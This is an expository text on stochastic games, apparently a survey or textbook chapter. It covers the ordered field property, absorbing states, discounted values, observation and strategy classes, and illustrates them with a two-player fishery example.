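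MDPs and zero-sum matrix games have the ordered field property, but Shapley observed in 1953 that stochastic games do not always have it. In *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games*, Avrachenkov, Ejov and colleagues (2017) showed that the values are still algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with rational coefficients) when the data are algebraic.

Vrieze traces the failure to a product of two unknowns. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $v(s)$ be a total that player 1 tries to guarantee from state $s$ with a stationary strategy $\pi_1$. For every action $b$ of player 2, these numbers must satisfy

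$$v(s) \le \sum_{a} \pi_1(a \mid s) \Big[ r_1(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s') \Big].$$

Player 1 must find both $\pi_1$ and $v$, and their product appears in the inequality. Restricting which players influence the transitions can remove this product or keep it from complicating the problem.

### Classes of transition structure

The table lists the main classes and what must hold in two-player games with rational data. In the conditions, $k$ is a fixed player and $k(s)$ is a player who may vary with the state $s$.

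| Class | Condition | Rational solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Action-independent | $p(s' \mid s,a) = p(s' \mid s)$ | yes |
| Single controller | $p(s' \mid s,a) = p(s' \mid s,a_k)$ | yes |
| Switching controller | $p(s' \mid s,a) = p(s' \mid s,a_{k(s)})$ | yes, if zero-sum |
| Turn-based | $A_j(s)$ has one element for every $j \ne k(s)$ | yes |
| Additive transitions | $p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_i p_i(s' \mid s,a_i)$ | not guaranteed |
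| Additive transitions and payoffs | as above, and $r_i(s,a) = \sum_j r_{ij}(s,a_j)$ | guaranteed only if zero-sum |
| State-independent transitions, separable payoffs | $p(s' \mid s,a) = p(s' \mid a)$ and $r_i(s,a) = c_i(s) + g_i(a)$ | yes |

**Action-independent transitions.** If the weather alone determines whether the stock is healthy, the players' current actions don't affect which games they face later. Choosing one equilibrium of the one-shot game for each state therefore gives a stationary equilibrium of the whole game. In the fishery, both players would then overfish in both states.

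**A single controller.** Vrieze's example is an inspector who visits one site each day while a violator chooses where to break the law. The state is the inspector's present site, because it affects travel costs. Both players' choices affect the payoffs, but only the inspector's choice determines the next state. Suppose the inspector is player 2 and the game is zero-sum. The probabilities $p(s' \mid s,b)$ then do not depend on $a$, and since player 1's probabilities sum to 1, the inequality above becomes

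$$v(s) \le \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)\, r_1(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,b)\, v(s').$$

Without the product, the problem is a linear program, and a linear program with rational data has a rational solution if it has any. If player 1 controls the transitions, the same argument works from player 2's side. *An orderfield property for stochastic games when one player controls transition probabilities* (Parthasarathy and Raghavan, 1981) established the result for this class, and Vrieze reports similar results for two players with general payoffs.

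**A controller that switches with the state.** Vrieze suggests two-party politics as an example. The state is the party of the current president, whose conduct determines each party's chances at the next election. The opposition's actions affect payoffs but not those chances. The product now disappears only in some states, so a single linear program is no longer enough. For zero-sum games, Vrieze describes a procedure that reaches the exact solution in finitely many steps. It fixes one player's mixed actions in the states that player controls, solves the remaining single-controller game, and repeats. Filar, in *Ordered field property for stochastic games when the player who controls transitions*, had proved that zero-sum games in this class have rational values and rational optimal strategies. In an example from Avrachenkov and colleagues, with two states and three actions per player in each,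 the value in each state is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor with integer coefficients, so every rational discount factor gives a rational value.

In a **turn-based game**, the player who controls a state's transitions is also the only one with a choice there. In the previous section's turn-based fishery, player 1 chooses in H and player 2 in D. If player 1 restrains with probability $x$, the game stays in H with probability $(1+x)/2$. If player 2 restrains with probability $y$, the game moves from D to H with probability $y/2$. In a zero-sum turn-based game, both players have optimal strategies that are stationary and pure, and the values under these strategies solve linear equations. With general payoffs, the players may have to randomise. Hansen and Nie proved that two-player games with rational data still have a rational stationary equilibrium, but constructed three-player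 games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational.

In H, the fishery's transitions are additive. Each player who restrains adds one half to the probability that the stock stays healthy. This is equivalent to choosing one of the two players by a fair coin toss, with the stock staying healthy if that player restrained. In D, the transitions are not additive, because one player's restraint has no effect unless the other restrains too.

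Games with additive transitions do not always have the ordered field property, even though the special cases of single-controller and switching-controller games do. Raghavan, Tijs and Vrieze, in *On Stochastic Games with Additive Reward and Transition Structure*, give a zero-sum counterexample with two states and two actions per player in each state. A fair coin decides which player's action determines the next state, and with a discount factor of one half the value is irrational.

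Zero-sum games do have this property if the payoffs are additive as well. In each state, the current payoff plus the discounted value of the next state is then the sum of two terms, one depending only on player 1's action and the other only on player 2's. Each player can maximise or minimise their own term without considering the other's choice, so neither needs to randomise. The fishery's payoffs already have this form, since the effect of one player's overfishing on the payoffs does not depend on the other's action. If each player's restraint in D also contributed one quarter to the chance of recovery, the whole game would be additive, and its zero-sum version would have pure stationary optimal strategies.

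The same benefit does not extend to general-sum games, because the two players need not attach opposite values to the next states. Raghavan and colleagues give an additive game with four states, only one of which offers any choice, that has no equilibrium in pure stationary strategies. They also report that the ordered field property fails for such games. However, for any stationary equilibrium, there is one with the same payoffs in which each player randomises over at most two actions in each state.

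**State-independent transitions with separable payoffs.** Suppose the next state depends only on this season's catch, so the transition probabilities for H apply in both states, and let every payoff in D be 4 less than the corresponding payoff in H. Overfishing gains a player 1 now but lowers the chance of a healthy stock next season by one half, which reduces the player's expected discounted payoff by $\gamma \times \tfrac12 \times 4 = 2\gamma$. It has no later effect, because the state after next depends only on next season's catch. Each player therefore does better to restrain if $\gamma$ is above one half and to overfish if it is below, in either state and whatever the other player does.

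The same reasoning reduces any game in this class to a one-shot game with payoffs

$$g_i(a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\, c_i(s').$$

The players can use one solution of this game in every state. According to Vrieze, the ordered field property can fail if only one of the two conditions holds.

Restrictions on payoffs can be enough to guarantee the ordered field property in small games. In *A class of stochastic games with ordered field property*, Vrieze, Tijs and colleagues (1990) proved the property for discounted general-sum games with two players and two states in which one player controls the payoffs.

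### Absorbing states

A state $s$ is absorbing if $p(s \mid s,a) = 1$ for every joint action $a$ available in $s$. A game that enters such a state stays in it, and from then on the players repeat the same one-shot game.

In the fishery game, the stock can recover from the depleted state D if both players show restraint, so D is not an absorbing state of the game. If even one player always overfishes in D, the stock stays depleted forever, and D is absorbing in the chain induced by the players' strategies.

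Either player alone can also drive a healthy stock into D. If player 1 overfishes every season, a healthy stock stays healthy through each season with probability at most one half, whatever player 2 does. The chance that it is still healthy after ten seasons is less than 0.1%. Player 1 cannot protect the stock alone, because a healthy stock collapses half the time when player 1 restrains and player 2 overfishes.

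If a depleted stock could never recover, D would be an absorbing state and the fishery would be an absorbing game, a game with only one nonabsorbing state. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) credits Kohlberg with introducing the class in 1974. Several results about undiscounted stochastic games began as results about absorbing games.

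Solan and Vieille distinguish exits that one player can cause alone from joint exits, which require several players. If both fishery players are restraining in H, either can risk a collapse by overfishing alone. If a healthy stock instead always survived overfishing by one player but never by both, the game would move from joint restraint out of H only when both players overfished. Once one player was overfishing, though, the other could cause the exit alone.

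The kind of exit affects how soon the game reaches the absorbing state. If each player independently overfishes with probability 0.1 in H, the original transition rule gives a 10% chance of collapse each season, and the stock stays healthy for ten seasons on average. If collapse requires both players to overfish, the chance is only 1% and the average is a hundred seasons. Under either rule, the stock eventually collapses with probability 1, but a discount factor of 0.9 multiplies a payoff a hundred seasons away by less than 0.00003.

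A game can become trapped in a single absorbing state or in a set of several states. Hansen and Nie use such a set in games where the players must strictly alternate turns. A single absorbing state would leave the same player in control forever, so they use two states that lead to each other, one controlled by each player, both with zero payoffs.

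## Discounting and the value of a stationary profile

A stationary profile $\pi$ induces a matrix $P_\pi$. Together with the stage payoffs and the discount factor, this matrix determines the value of the profile, which is one number for each player and starting state.

### The discounted total

If the players follow $\pi$ from state $s$, player $i$'s value is

$$V_i^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big].$$

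It depends on the whole profile, because the other players' actions affect both player $i$'s payoffs and the states that follow.

If every stage payoff is at most $M$ in absolute value, the value is at most $M + \gamma M + \gamma^2 M + \dots = M/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value. The largest payoff in the fishery is 4, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ no discounted total can exceed 40. A player would reach 40 only by overfishing alone every season while the stock never collapsed, which has probability zero.

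Many papers multiply the total by $1-\gamma$ and call the result normalised. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so the normalised total is a weighted average of the stage payoffs. A payoff of 3 every season gives a total of 30 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 300 when $\gamma = 0.99$, but the normalised total is 3 in both cases. This makes normalised totals convenient for comparing discount factors and for taking limits. Under a stationary profile, they approach the long-run average payoff as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

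### Two readings of the discount factor

One reading of the discount factor $\gamma$ is that players are impatient, or could earn interest on what they receive now. *Limit value in stochastic games* gives the conversion $\gamma = 1/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the per-round interest rate. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11.1%, since 0.9 invested at that rate grows to 1 by the next round.

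In the other reading, players don't discount, but play stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each round, whatever they have done. Round $t$ then takes place with probability $\gamma^t$, so its payoff is weighted by $\gamma^t$ in the expected total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, play lasts ten rounds on average. The two readings can be combined. If players discount payoffs by a factor of 0.96 per season and the fishery closes for good with probability 1/16 after each season, the overall discount factor is $0.96 \times 15/16 = 0.9$.

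The two readings give the same expected total but different spreads of outcomes. If both players always restrain in a healthy stock, each impatient player gets a discounted total of exactly 30. In the stopping version, each player gets 3 per season until play ends, so the total varies. It is only 3 one time in ten, and 21 or less slightly more than half the time. Players who care only about expected totals would treat both situations the same way.

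The normalised total is also the expected payoff in the last round of a game that stops at random. Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, describe a game like this, where one player pays the other only once, when play stops, and the amount depends on the final state. Round $t$ is the last with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which is its weight in the normalised total.

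In Shapley's original model, players collected a payoff every round, and the stopping probability could depend on the state and the joint action but was always positive. Kalogiannis shows that if $\delta$ is the smallest of these probabilities, the expected total payoff is at most $M + (1-\delta)M + (1-\delta)^2 M + \dots = M/\delta$. This is the earlier bound with $\delta$ in place of $1-\gamma$. Play in such a game ends after finitely many rounds with probability 1, according to the entry *Stochastic game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

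As with the state-dependent discount factors discussed earlier, adding an absorbing state that pays 0 allows a game with varying stopping probabilities to use a constant discount factor. If the fishery closes for good with probability 0.3 after any season in which someone overfishes, and 0.1 otherwise, one can use $\gamma = 0.9$ throughout and let the game move to the extra state with probability $2/9$ after a season with overfishing. The fishery's probability of staying open after such a season is then represented by $0.9 \times 7/9 = 0.7$.

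*On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* dropped Shapley's condition that play must end. Without stopping or discounting, total payoffs in the fishery would be infinite under both joint restraint and joint overfishing, so such games need another criterion, such as the long-run average payoff.

### The value equation

Let $r(s)$ be a player's expected stage payoff in state $s$ under the profile, and write $P$ for $P_\pi$. The player expects $r(s)$ in the first round. The next round begins in state $s'$ with probability $P(s,s')$, and because all strategies are stationary, play from there on is just like play that starts in $s'$, except that every payoff arrives one round later. Therefore

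$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, V(s').$$

With the values and payoffs written as column vectors, this becomes

$$V = r + \gamma P V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Unlike the Bellman optimality equation, this equation has no maximum in it, because the profile already fixes what everyone does. It is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. The matrix $P$ is common to all players, and only $r$ differs from one player to another.

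The inverse of $I - \gamma P$ exists because $\gamma < 1$ and $P$ is a stochastic matrix, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and each row adds up to 1. Suppose $(I - \gamma P)x = 0$, so that $x = \gamma P x$. Each entry of $Px$ is a weighted average of the entries of $x$, so its absolute value is at most the largest absolute value in $x$. The largest absolute value in $x$ is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, which is possible only if $x = 0$. If $\gamma$ were 1, the inverse would not exist, because a vector of ones satisfies $x = Px$.

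Suppose both fishery players restrain in both states and $\gamma = 0.9$. The two equations are

$$V(H) = 3 + 0.9\,V(H), \qquad V(D) = 0 + 0.9\big[\tfrac12 V(H) + \tfrac12 V(D)\big].$$

The first equation gives $V(H) = 30$. Substituting this into the second gives $0.55\,V(D) = 13.5$, so $V(D) \approx 24.55$. The table lists each player's values for this profile and two others.

| What both players do | $V(H)$ | $V(D)$ | Normalised values |
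|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain in both states | 30 | 24.55 | 3 and 2.45 |
| Overfish in both states | 11 | 10 | 1.1 and 1 |
| Restrain in H, overfish in D | 30 | 10 | 3 and 1 |

The first and third profiles have the same value in H because a healthy stock never collapses under either, so the plan for D has no effect. In D, each player loses 1 per season under joint restraint until the stock recovers, but the value of joint restraint is 14.55 higher than that of joint overfishing. These values don't show whether the profiles are equilibria, since a player might gain by deviating alone.

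The comparison in D depends on the discount factor. For general $\gamma$, restraint in both states gives

$$V(D) = \frac{1.5\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-0.5\gamma)},$$

while joint overfishing gives $1/(1-\gamma)$. The two are equal at $\gamma = \tfrac12$, where both are 2. Below that, the players are too impatient for a joint recovery effort to be worthwhile, even if each could count on the other.

Players can also have different values under the same profile. If player 1 always restrains and player 2 always overfishes, a healthy stock stays healthy each season with probability one half and never recovers once depleted. Player 1's values are then 1.82 in H and 0 in D, while player 2's are 15.45 in H and 10 in D.

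### Discounted visits

The inverse matrix can be written as a sum:

$$(I - \gamma P)^{-1} = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \gamma^3 P^3 + \dots$$

Since $P^t$ contains the transition probabilities over $t$ rounds, the entry of the inverse in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the expected number of discounted visits to $s'$ when play starts in $s$, where a visit in round $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. In the stopping version, this entry is the expected number of rounds that play spends in $s'$ before it ends.

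A profile's value is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times the expected stage payoff. For restraint in both states, the visits are

$$(I - 0.9P)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 8.18 & 1.82 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the states in the order H, D. From D, the players therefore have 1.82 discounted seasons with a depleted stock, which pay nothing, and 8.18 with a healthy one, which pay 3 each. This again gives 24.55.

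Each row sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 10, so multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ gives a probability distribution over states. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is often called the "discounted state occupancy measure". It appears, for example, in the policy-gradient formulas that Ding (2026) derives in *Reinforcement Learning* for improving a strategy in small steps.

Discounted visits depend on the starting state even when long-run frequencies do not. Suppose each player restrains with probability 0.9 in H and always restrains in D. In the long run, the stock is healthy in five sixths of seasons, wherever it starts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the discounted share of seasons with a healthy stock is about 86% starting from H and 70% starting from D, because the first few seasons have the most weight. The corresponding values are 24.92 and 20.39.

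### Mixing between two strategies does not average their values

Now let each player independently restrain in H with probability $p$, and let both always overfish in D. The value in D is 10. In H, a player's own overfishing adds 1 to the player's payoff and the other's overfishing subtracts 2, so each expects $3 + (1-p) - 2(1-p) = 2 + p$. The stock stays healthy with probability $p$. The value equation is

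$$V(H) = 2 + p + 0.9\big[p\,V(H) + (1-p) \times 10\big],$$

which gives

$$V(H) = \frac{11 - 8p}{1 - 0.9p}.$$

At $p = 0$ this is 11 and at $p = 1$ it is 30, as in the table. At $p = \tfrac12$ it is $7/0.55 \approx 12.73$. If the players tossed one shared coin at the start to decide whether both would always restrain in H or both would always overfish there, each player's expected value would be the average of 11 and 30, which is 20.5.

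The lack of coordination between the players does not explain the gap. If they shared a new coin toss every season and both followed the result, each would still expect 2.5 per season in H, the stock would still survive half the time, and the value would again be 12.73.

The value depends on how long the stock stays healthy. Starting from H, the discounted number of healthy seasons is $1/(1-0.9p)$. A single coin toss at the outset gives either ten such seasons or one, an average of 5.5. Randomising afresh every season gives 1.82, because one bad season depletes the stock for good. Most of the benefit of restraint comes when $p$ is close to 1. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.9 increases the value from 11 to 20, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds another 10.

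The value is not linear in one player's strategy either. Let player 2 restrain in H, let player 1 restrain there with probability $x$, and let both overfish in D. Player 1's value in H is

$$V_1(H) = \frac{8.5 - 5.5x}{0.55 - 0.45x}.$$

This is 15.45 at $x = 0$, 30 at $x = 1$ and 17.69 at $x = \tfrac12$. It is not linear in $x$, because the value at $x = \tfrac12$ is well below 22.73, the average of the other two. In a one-shot game, a player's expected payoff is always linear in that player's own mixed strategy.

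Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, derive the general form from Cramer's rule, which expresses the solution of a linear system as a ratio of determinants:

$$V(s) = \frac{d_s}{d_0},$$

where $d_0$ is the determinant of $I - \gamma P$, and $d_s$ is the determinant of the same matrix with $r$ in place of the column for $s$. (They use normalised totals, which multiplies $r$ by $1-\gamma$.) If one player changes the mixed action in a single state, only one row of each matrix changes, and it changes linearly. Both determinants are then linear in that player's action probabilities. With two actions in that state, the value is a ratio of two linear functions of one probability, as in the formula above. Such a ratio is curved in general, but since $d_0$ is never zero, it rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant as the probability goes from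 0 to 1.

### How many rounds matter

Discounting makes the distant future negligible, and the formula for a geometric series shows how distant it has to be. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything from round $L$ onwards contributes at most

$$\gamma^L + \gamma^{L+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^L}{1-\gamma}.$$

Ding uses this bound to replace an infinite game with one of $L$ rounds. Since $\gamma \le e^{-(1-\gamma)}$, the contribution is at most $e^{-(1-\gamma)L}/(1-\gamma)$. This is no larger than $\varepsilon/2$ if

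$$L \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $10 \ln 200 \approx 52.98$, so 53 rounds are enough, though summing the geometric series exactly gives 51. The missing rounds account for at most $\varepsilon/2$. If no player can gain more than $\varepsilon/2$ by deviating in the shorter game, then no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ in the infinite game.

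Greater accuracy adds far fewer rounds to the bound than greater patience does. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the bound from 53 rounds to 77, whereas raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it from 53 to 761. The bound also depends on the scale of the payoffs. The fishery's payoffs go up to 4, so the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 8, and an accuracy of 0.1 in the fishery's own units takes 67 seasons.

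*Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* measures progress through a discounted game by the total normalised weight of the rounds so far, which is $1 - \gamma^L$ after $L$ rounds. By this measure, a game with $\gamma = 0.9$ passes its halfway point in the seventh round, and one with $\gamma = 0.99$ in the 69th.

Yorulmaz and colleagues use truncation to extend results about learning in games with a fixed number of rounds to discounted games. In their method, players learn independently by repeatedly playing an $L$-round game. After $T$ repetitions the error is of order $T^{-3/(3L+1)}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of repetitions that grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{L+1/3}$. For a fixed discount factor, $L$ only has to grow in proportion to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so the number of repetitions grows faster than any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$ but much more slowly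 than an exponential function of $1/\varepsilon$.

### Why every restart looks alike

Suppose the game reaches state $s$ in round $t$. The payoffs already received no longer depend on anything the players do. The payoffs still to come contribute

$$\gamma^t \big( r_i(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\, r_i(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) + \gamma^2 r_i(s_{t+2},a_{t+2}) + \dots \big).$$

The bracket has the same form as the total in a new game that starts in $s$, and the factor $\gamma^t$ in front of it does not affect how players rank the ways of continuing. Since the transition probabilities do not depend on $t$ either, players in state $s$ face the same situation in round 100 as in round 0, apart from what they remember. In the stopping version with $\gamma = 0.9$, a game that reaches round 100 lasts ten more rounds on average, including round 100.

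A known last round removes this symmetry. Suppose a planner chooses both fishery players' actions to maximise their combined discounted payoff, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a fixed final season. The planner always chooses restraint in H. In D, the best choice depends on how many seasons are left:

| Seasons left, including this one | Per player if both restrain in D now | Per player if both overfish in D now |
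|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 5.20 | 4.08 |

Each entry assumes that the planner chooses optimally in later seasons. Letting the stock recover is worthwhile when three or more seasons are left, but with two or fewer there is too little time to benefit. The best action thus depends on the date as well as the state, so no stationary strategy for the planner is optimal. Ding restores stationarity by adding the round number to the state, which gives a 53-season fishery 106 states instead of two.

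The discount factor also has to be constant over time. If it were 0.9 for the first twenty seasons and 0.4 afterwards, joint restraint in D would be better than joint overfishing at the start but worse after the change.

In Sorin's account of zero-sum games, when players maximise the average payoff over $n$ rounds, the current round has weight $1/n$, which becomes $1/(n-1)$ in the next round. The values therefore come from a chain of equations, one for each number of rounds left. With discounting, "the model itself is stationary", because the current round always has weight $1-\gamma$ and the future has weight $\gamma$. The values therefore solve one equation in which the same unknowns appear on both sides.

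### Discount factors that vary with the state

The discount factor may vary from state to state without losing this symmetry. If $\gamma(s)$ is the factor for state $s$, the weight on the payoff in round $t$ is the product $\gamma(s_0)\gamma(s_1)\cdots\gamma(s_{t-1})$. The value equation becomes

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma(s) \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, V(s').$$

Players now influence how heavily they discount, because their actions affect which states they pass through. With the earlier example's factors of 0.9 in H and 0.6 in D, restraint in both states is still worth 30 in H, but its value in D falls from 24.55 to 12.86. Overfishing in both states is worth 4.25 in H and 2.5 in D.

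When the discount factor varies by state, normalising changes the relative weight of payoffs in different states. Gimbert and Zielonka multiply each payoff by $1-\gamma(s)$ for the state in which it arises, which here means 0.1 in H and 0.4 in D, so a payoff in D gains weight relative to one in H. Without these factors, restraint in both states is worth about five times as much as overfishing when play starts from D, but with them it is worth only 1.29 times as much. The factors make sense if players receive a payoff only when play stops, but Gimbert and Zielonka find them hard to interpret if discounting represents the falling value of money over time.

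*Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* extends the theory to two-player zero-sum games in which either player can stop at any time, for a final payoff that depends on the state and on who stopped. Earlier work had covered variable discount factors for a single decision maker and for games in which the players cannot choose to stop. The paper also allows an infinite list of states and payoffs with no upper limit, such as a service cost proportional to the size of a population.

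The results require three conditions:

- The discount factors must all be at most some number $\bar\gamma$ that is itself below 1.
- Payoffs must not grow too fast. There must be a function $w(s) \ge 1$ such that all payoffs in state $s$ are at most a constant times $w(s)$ in absolute value, and the expected value of $w$ in the next round is at most $m\,w(s)$, where $1 \le m < 1/\bar\gamma$.
- In every state, the action sets must be compact, and the payoffs, the transition probabilities and the expected next value of $w$ must vary continuously with the actions.

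The first condition always holds with finitely many states, but can fail with infinitely many. Suppose the states are 2, 3, 4, …, the game always moves from $k$ to $k+1$, and the discount factor in state $k$ is $1 - 1/k^2$. Every factor is below 1, but their product stays above one half, so a payoff of 1 in every round has an infinite discounted total.

The second condition lets payoffs grow as long as discounting outpaces the growth. If $\bar\gamma = 0.9$ and service costs are proportional to a population that grows by 5% per round on average, the discounted cost is multiplied by at most $0.9 \times 1.05 = 0.945$ each round, on average, and the expected total is finite. With growth of 12%, the product is 1.008 and the condition fails.

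Under these conditions, the game has a value, and there is an equilibrium in which both the players' actions and their decisions to stop depend only on the current state. The proof again uses a contraction, with $\kappa = \bar\gamma m$ as the discount factor and errors in state $s$ measured relative to $w(s)$. It also shows that the error remaining after any step of value iteration is at most $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ times the size of the last change. If $\kappa = 0.9$ and the last change was 0.01, the error is at most 0.09, measured relative to $w$. If the action sets are finite, each update in a state requires solving one matrix game by linear programming.

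## What players observe and which strategies they can use

A player's actions can depend only on what that player has seen. The history at round $t$ is the sequence

$$h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t),$$

which contains every state up to the current one and every earlier joint action. Under full observation, every player knows $h_t$ before choosing an action in round $t$.

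### The two parts of full observation

Under full observation, players see the current state and, after each round, everyone's actions. Players can have one kind of information without the other. In one model that Yorulmaz and colleagues study, a player sees the states but only their own actions and costs. Two fishing crews, by contrast, could watch each other's boats all season without knowing how many fish are left.

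Under full observation, players see each other's actions but not the probabilities with which those actions were chosen. A player who restrains in H with probability 0.9 has about a 35% chance of never overfishing in ten healthy seasons. If that happens, nobody could tell from those ten seasons whether the player always restrains.

The theory usually assumes that players know the payoffs and the transition function as well as the history. In the learning setting of *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022), players don't know the payoffs or the transition function in advance and have to discover both by playing.

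### Why this is not perfect information

Even with full observation, players do not see what the others are choosing in the current round. Player 1 in the fishery knows the state of the stock and all of player 2's past actions, but not whether player 2 is overfishing this season. In a game of perfect information, only one player has a choice at a time, and that player knows all earlier choices. A Markov game with full observation therefore has perfect information only if it is turn-based.

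Splitting each round in two, so that player 1 acts in the first half and player 2 in the second, does not remove the difference. The state in the second half must include player 1's action, since the payoffs depend on it, and player 2 sees the state. In matching pennies, keeping Row's coin secret would therefore require a state that Column can see only in part.

Authors use these terms differently. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, uses "perfect information" for turn-based games, a case that Hansen and Nie trace back to Shapley. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, study games in which everyone knows all past actions, and note that these are also called games of "almost perfect information" or "perfect monitoring". He and Sun (2020), in *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information*, also use "almost perfect information"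 for games with simultaneous moves. The fishery has almost perfect information in this sense. In reinforcement learning, "fully observed" may refer to the state alone. For example, Garrido-Merchán's definition of a Markov game requires all players to observe the state but does not mention past actions.

### Four classes of strategy

A strategy gives a probability distribution over a player's actions after every history. Each class of strategies below contains the next, and the example given for each class does not belong to the next one.

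- A history-dependent strategy may use all of $h_t$. An example is "restrain until the other player overfishes, then overfish for ever".
- A Markov strategy may use only the current state and the round number. An example is "restrain in H for the first twenty seasons, and otherwise overfish".
- A stationary strategy may use only the current state. An example is "restrain with probability 0.9 in H, and overfish in D".
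- A pure stationary strategy picks one action for each state and never randomises. An example is "restrain in H, and overfish in D".

The first example is not a Markov strategy. Suppose player 2 uses it and the game starts in H. The stock may be healthy in the second season whether or not player 1 overfished in the first. The state and the round number are the same in both cases, but player 2 restrains in one and overfishes in the other.

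A strategy can also depend on the player's own past actions. Suppose again that player 1 tosses a coin once to decide whether to restrain for ever or overfish for ever. Each option is stationary, but the mixture is not, because player 1 must remember its first action. The mixture is equivalent to restraining with probability one half in the first season and then repeating whichever action it chose in every later season.

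In Neyman's terminology, a mixed strategy is a single random draw among complete pure strategies, and a behavioural strategy is a rule that randomises afresh after every history. If players remember everything they have seen and done, every mixed strategy has a behavioural counterpart that gives the same probability to every course of play, and vice versa. The behavioural counterpart of a mixture of stationary strategies may need memory, as the coin toss shows.

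The names of the classes vary too. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), writers on stochastic games usually say "behavioral", "positional" and "pure" where others say history-dependent, stationary and deterministic. For Maskin and Tirole, a Markov strategy depends only on the part of the past that matters for payoffs. They derive that part from the game, which leaves the modeller less freedom to choose the states. Roughly, they use the coarsest grouping of histories of the same length in which players have the same preferences over what to do next after every history in a group. If last season's joint action is part of the fishery's state but carries no fine or other consequence, a Markov strategy in their sense cannot depend on it, which rules out "restrain if the other player restrained last season".

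### Counting strategies

Each fishery player has two actions in each of two states, and therefore $2 \times 2 = 4$ pure stationary strategies.

There are far more history-dependent plans. Suppose the game starts in H. Joint restraint leads only to H, joint overfishing only to D, and each of the other two joint actions to either state, so six histories can precede the second season's decision. Together with the first season's decision, that makes seven decision points with two actions at each, so a player has $2^7 = 128$ pure plans for the first two seasons.

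Three of the six histories end in H, and each can continue in six ways. The other three end in D, and each can continue in five ways, because only joint restraint gives a depleted stock a chance to recover. That adds $3 \times 6 + 3 \times 5 = 33$ decision points in the third season.

| | First two seasons | First three seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 7 | 40 |
| Pure history-dependent plans | 128 | about 1.1 trillion |
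| Pure Markov plans | 8 | 32 |
| Pure stationary strategies | 4 | 4 |

Many of the 128 plans differ only in what a player would do after departing from the plan. A player who follows a plan to restrain in the first season never reaches the three histories in which that player overfished. Only three second-season decisions matter for each first action, which leaves $2 \times 2^3 = 16$ plans that can lead to different play. A strategy must still, by definition, specify an action after every history.

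If players can randomise, a stationary strategy for the fishery consists of two probabilities, one for restraint in each state. Each such strategy is a point in a square whose corners are the four pure stationary strategies. A behavioural strategy needs a probability for every history, so it requires seven numbers for two seasons and 40 for three.

In an infinite game, even a Markov strategy takes infinitely many numbers to specify. Discounting makes late rounds unimportant, so Daskalakis and colleagues specify the strategy in full for a limited number of rounds and then switch to a fixed rule. For the fishery, the earlier calculation gave 67 seasons for an accuracy of 0.1. A Markov strategy for those first 67 seasons still has 133 probabilities when play starts in H.

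### When players need to see actions

A player needs to see only the current state to follow a stationary strategy, and must also know the round number to follow a Markov strategy. Vrieze points out that a stationary strategy that is nearly optimal under full observation remains nearly optimal if players can see only the current state. Hiding past actions removes some of the opponent's strategies and adds none, so the stationary strategy still guarantees at least as much as before. A stationary Nash equilibrium also remains an equilibrium, because each player has fewer ways to deviate.

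Seeing one another's actions matters when players use strategies that punish, which can support equilibria that stationary strategies cannot. Players who cannot see these actions may still be able to infer them. In H, a fishery player can infer the other's action from their own payoff, which is different for each of the four joint actions.

In D, payoffs reveal nothing, since a player who restrains receives 0 whatever the other does. The next state gives only a partial clue. If the stock recovers, both players must have restrained, but even under joint restraint it stays depleted half the time. Suppose player 1 restrains and initially thinks player 2 is equally likely to restrain or overfish. If the stock does not recover, the probability that player 2 restrained falls to

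$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 1} = \frac13.$$

Punishing player 2 after every such season would therefore punish an innocent partner half the time. If player 1 waits for five failures in a row, a partner who always restrains is punished after only about 3% of five-season spells, but a partner who overfishes gains an extra 1 in each of the five seasons before punishment starts. Garrido-Merchán describes the same trade-off in repeated games with noisy signals. Punishment has to deter cheating, but it also lowers the players' payoffs when nobody has cheated.

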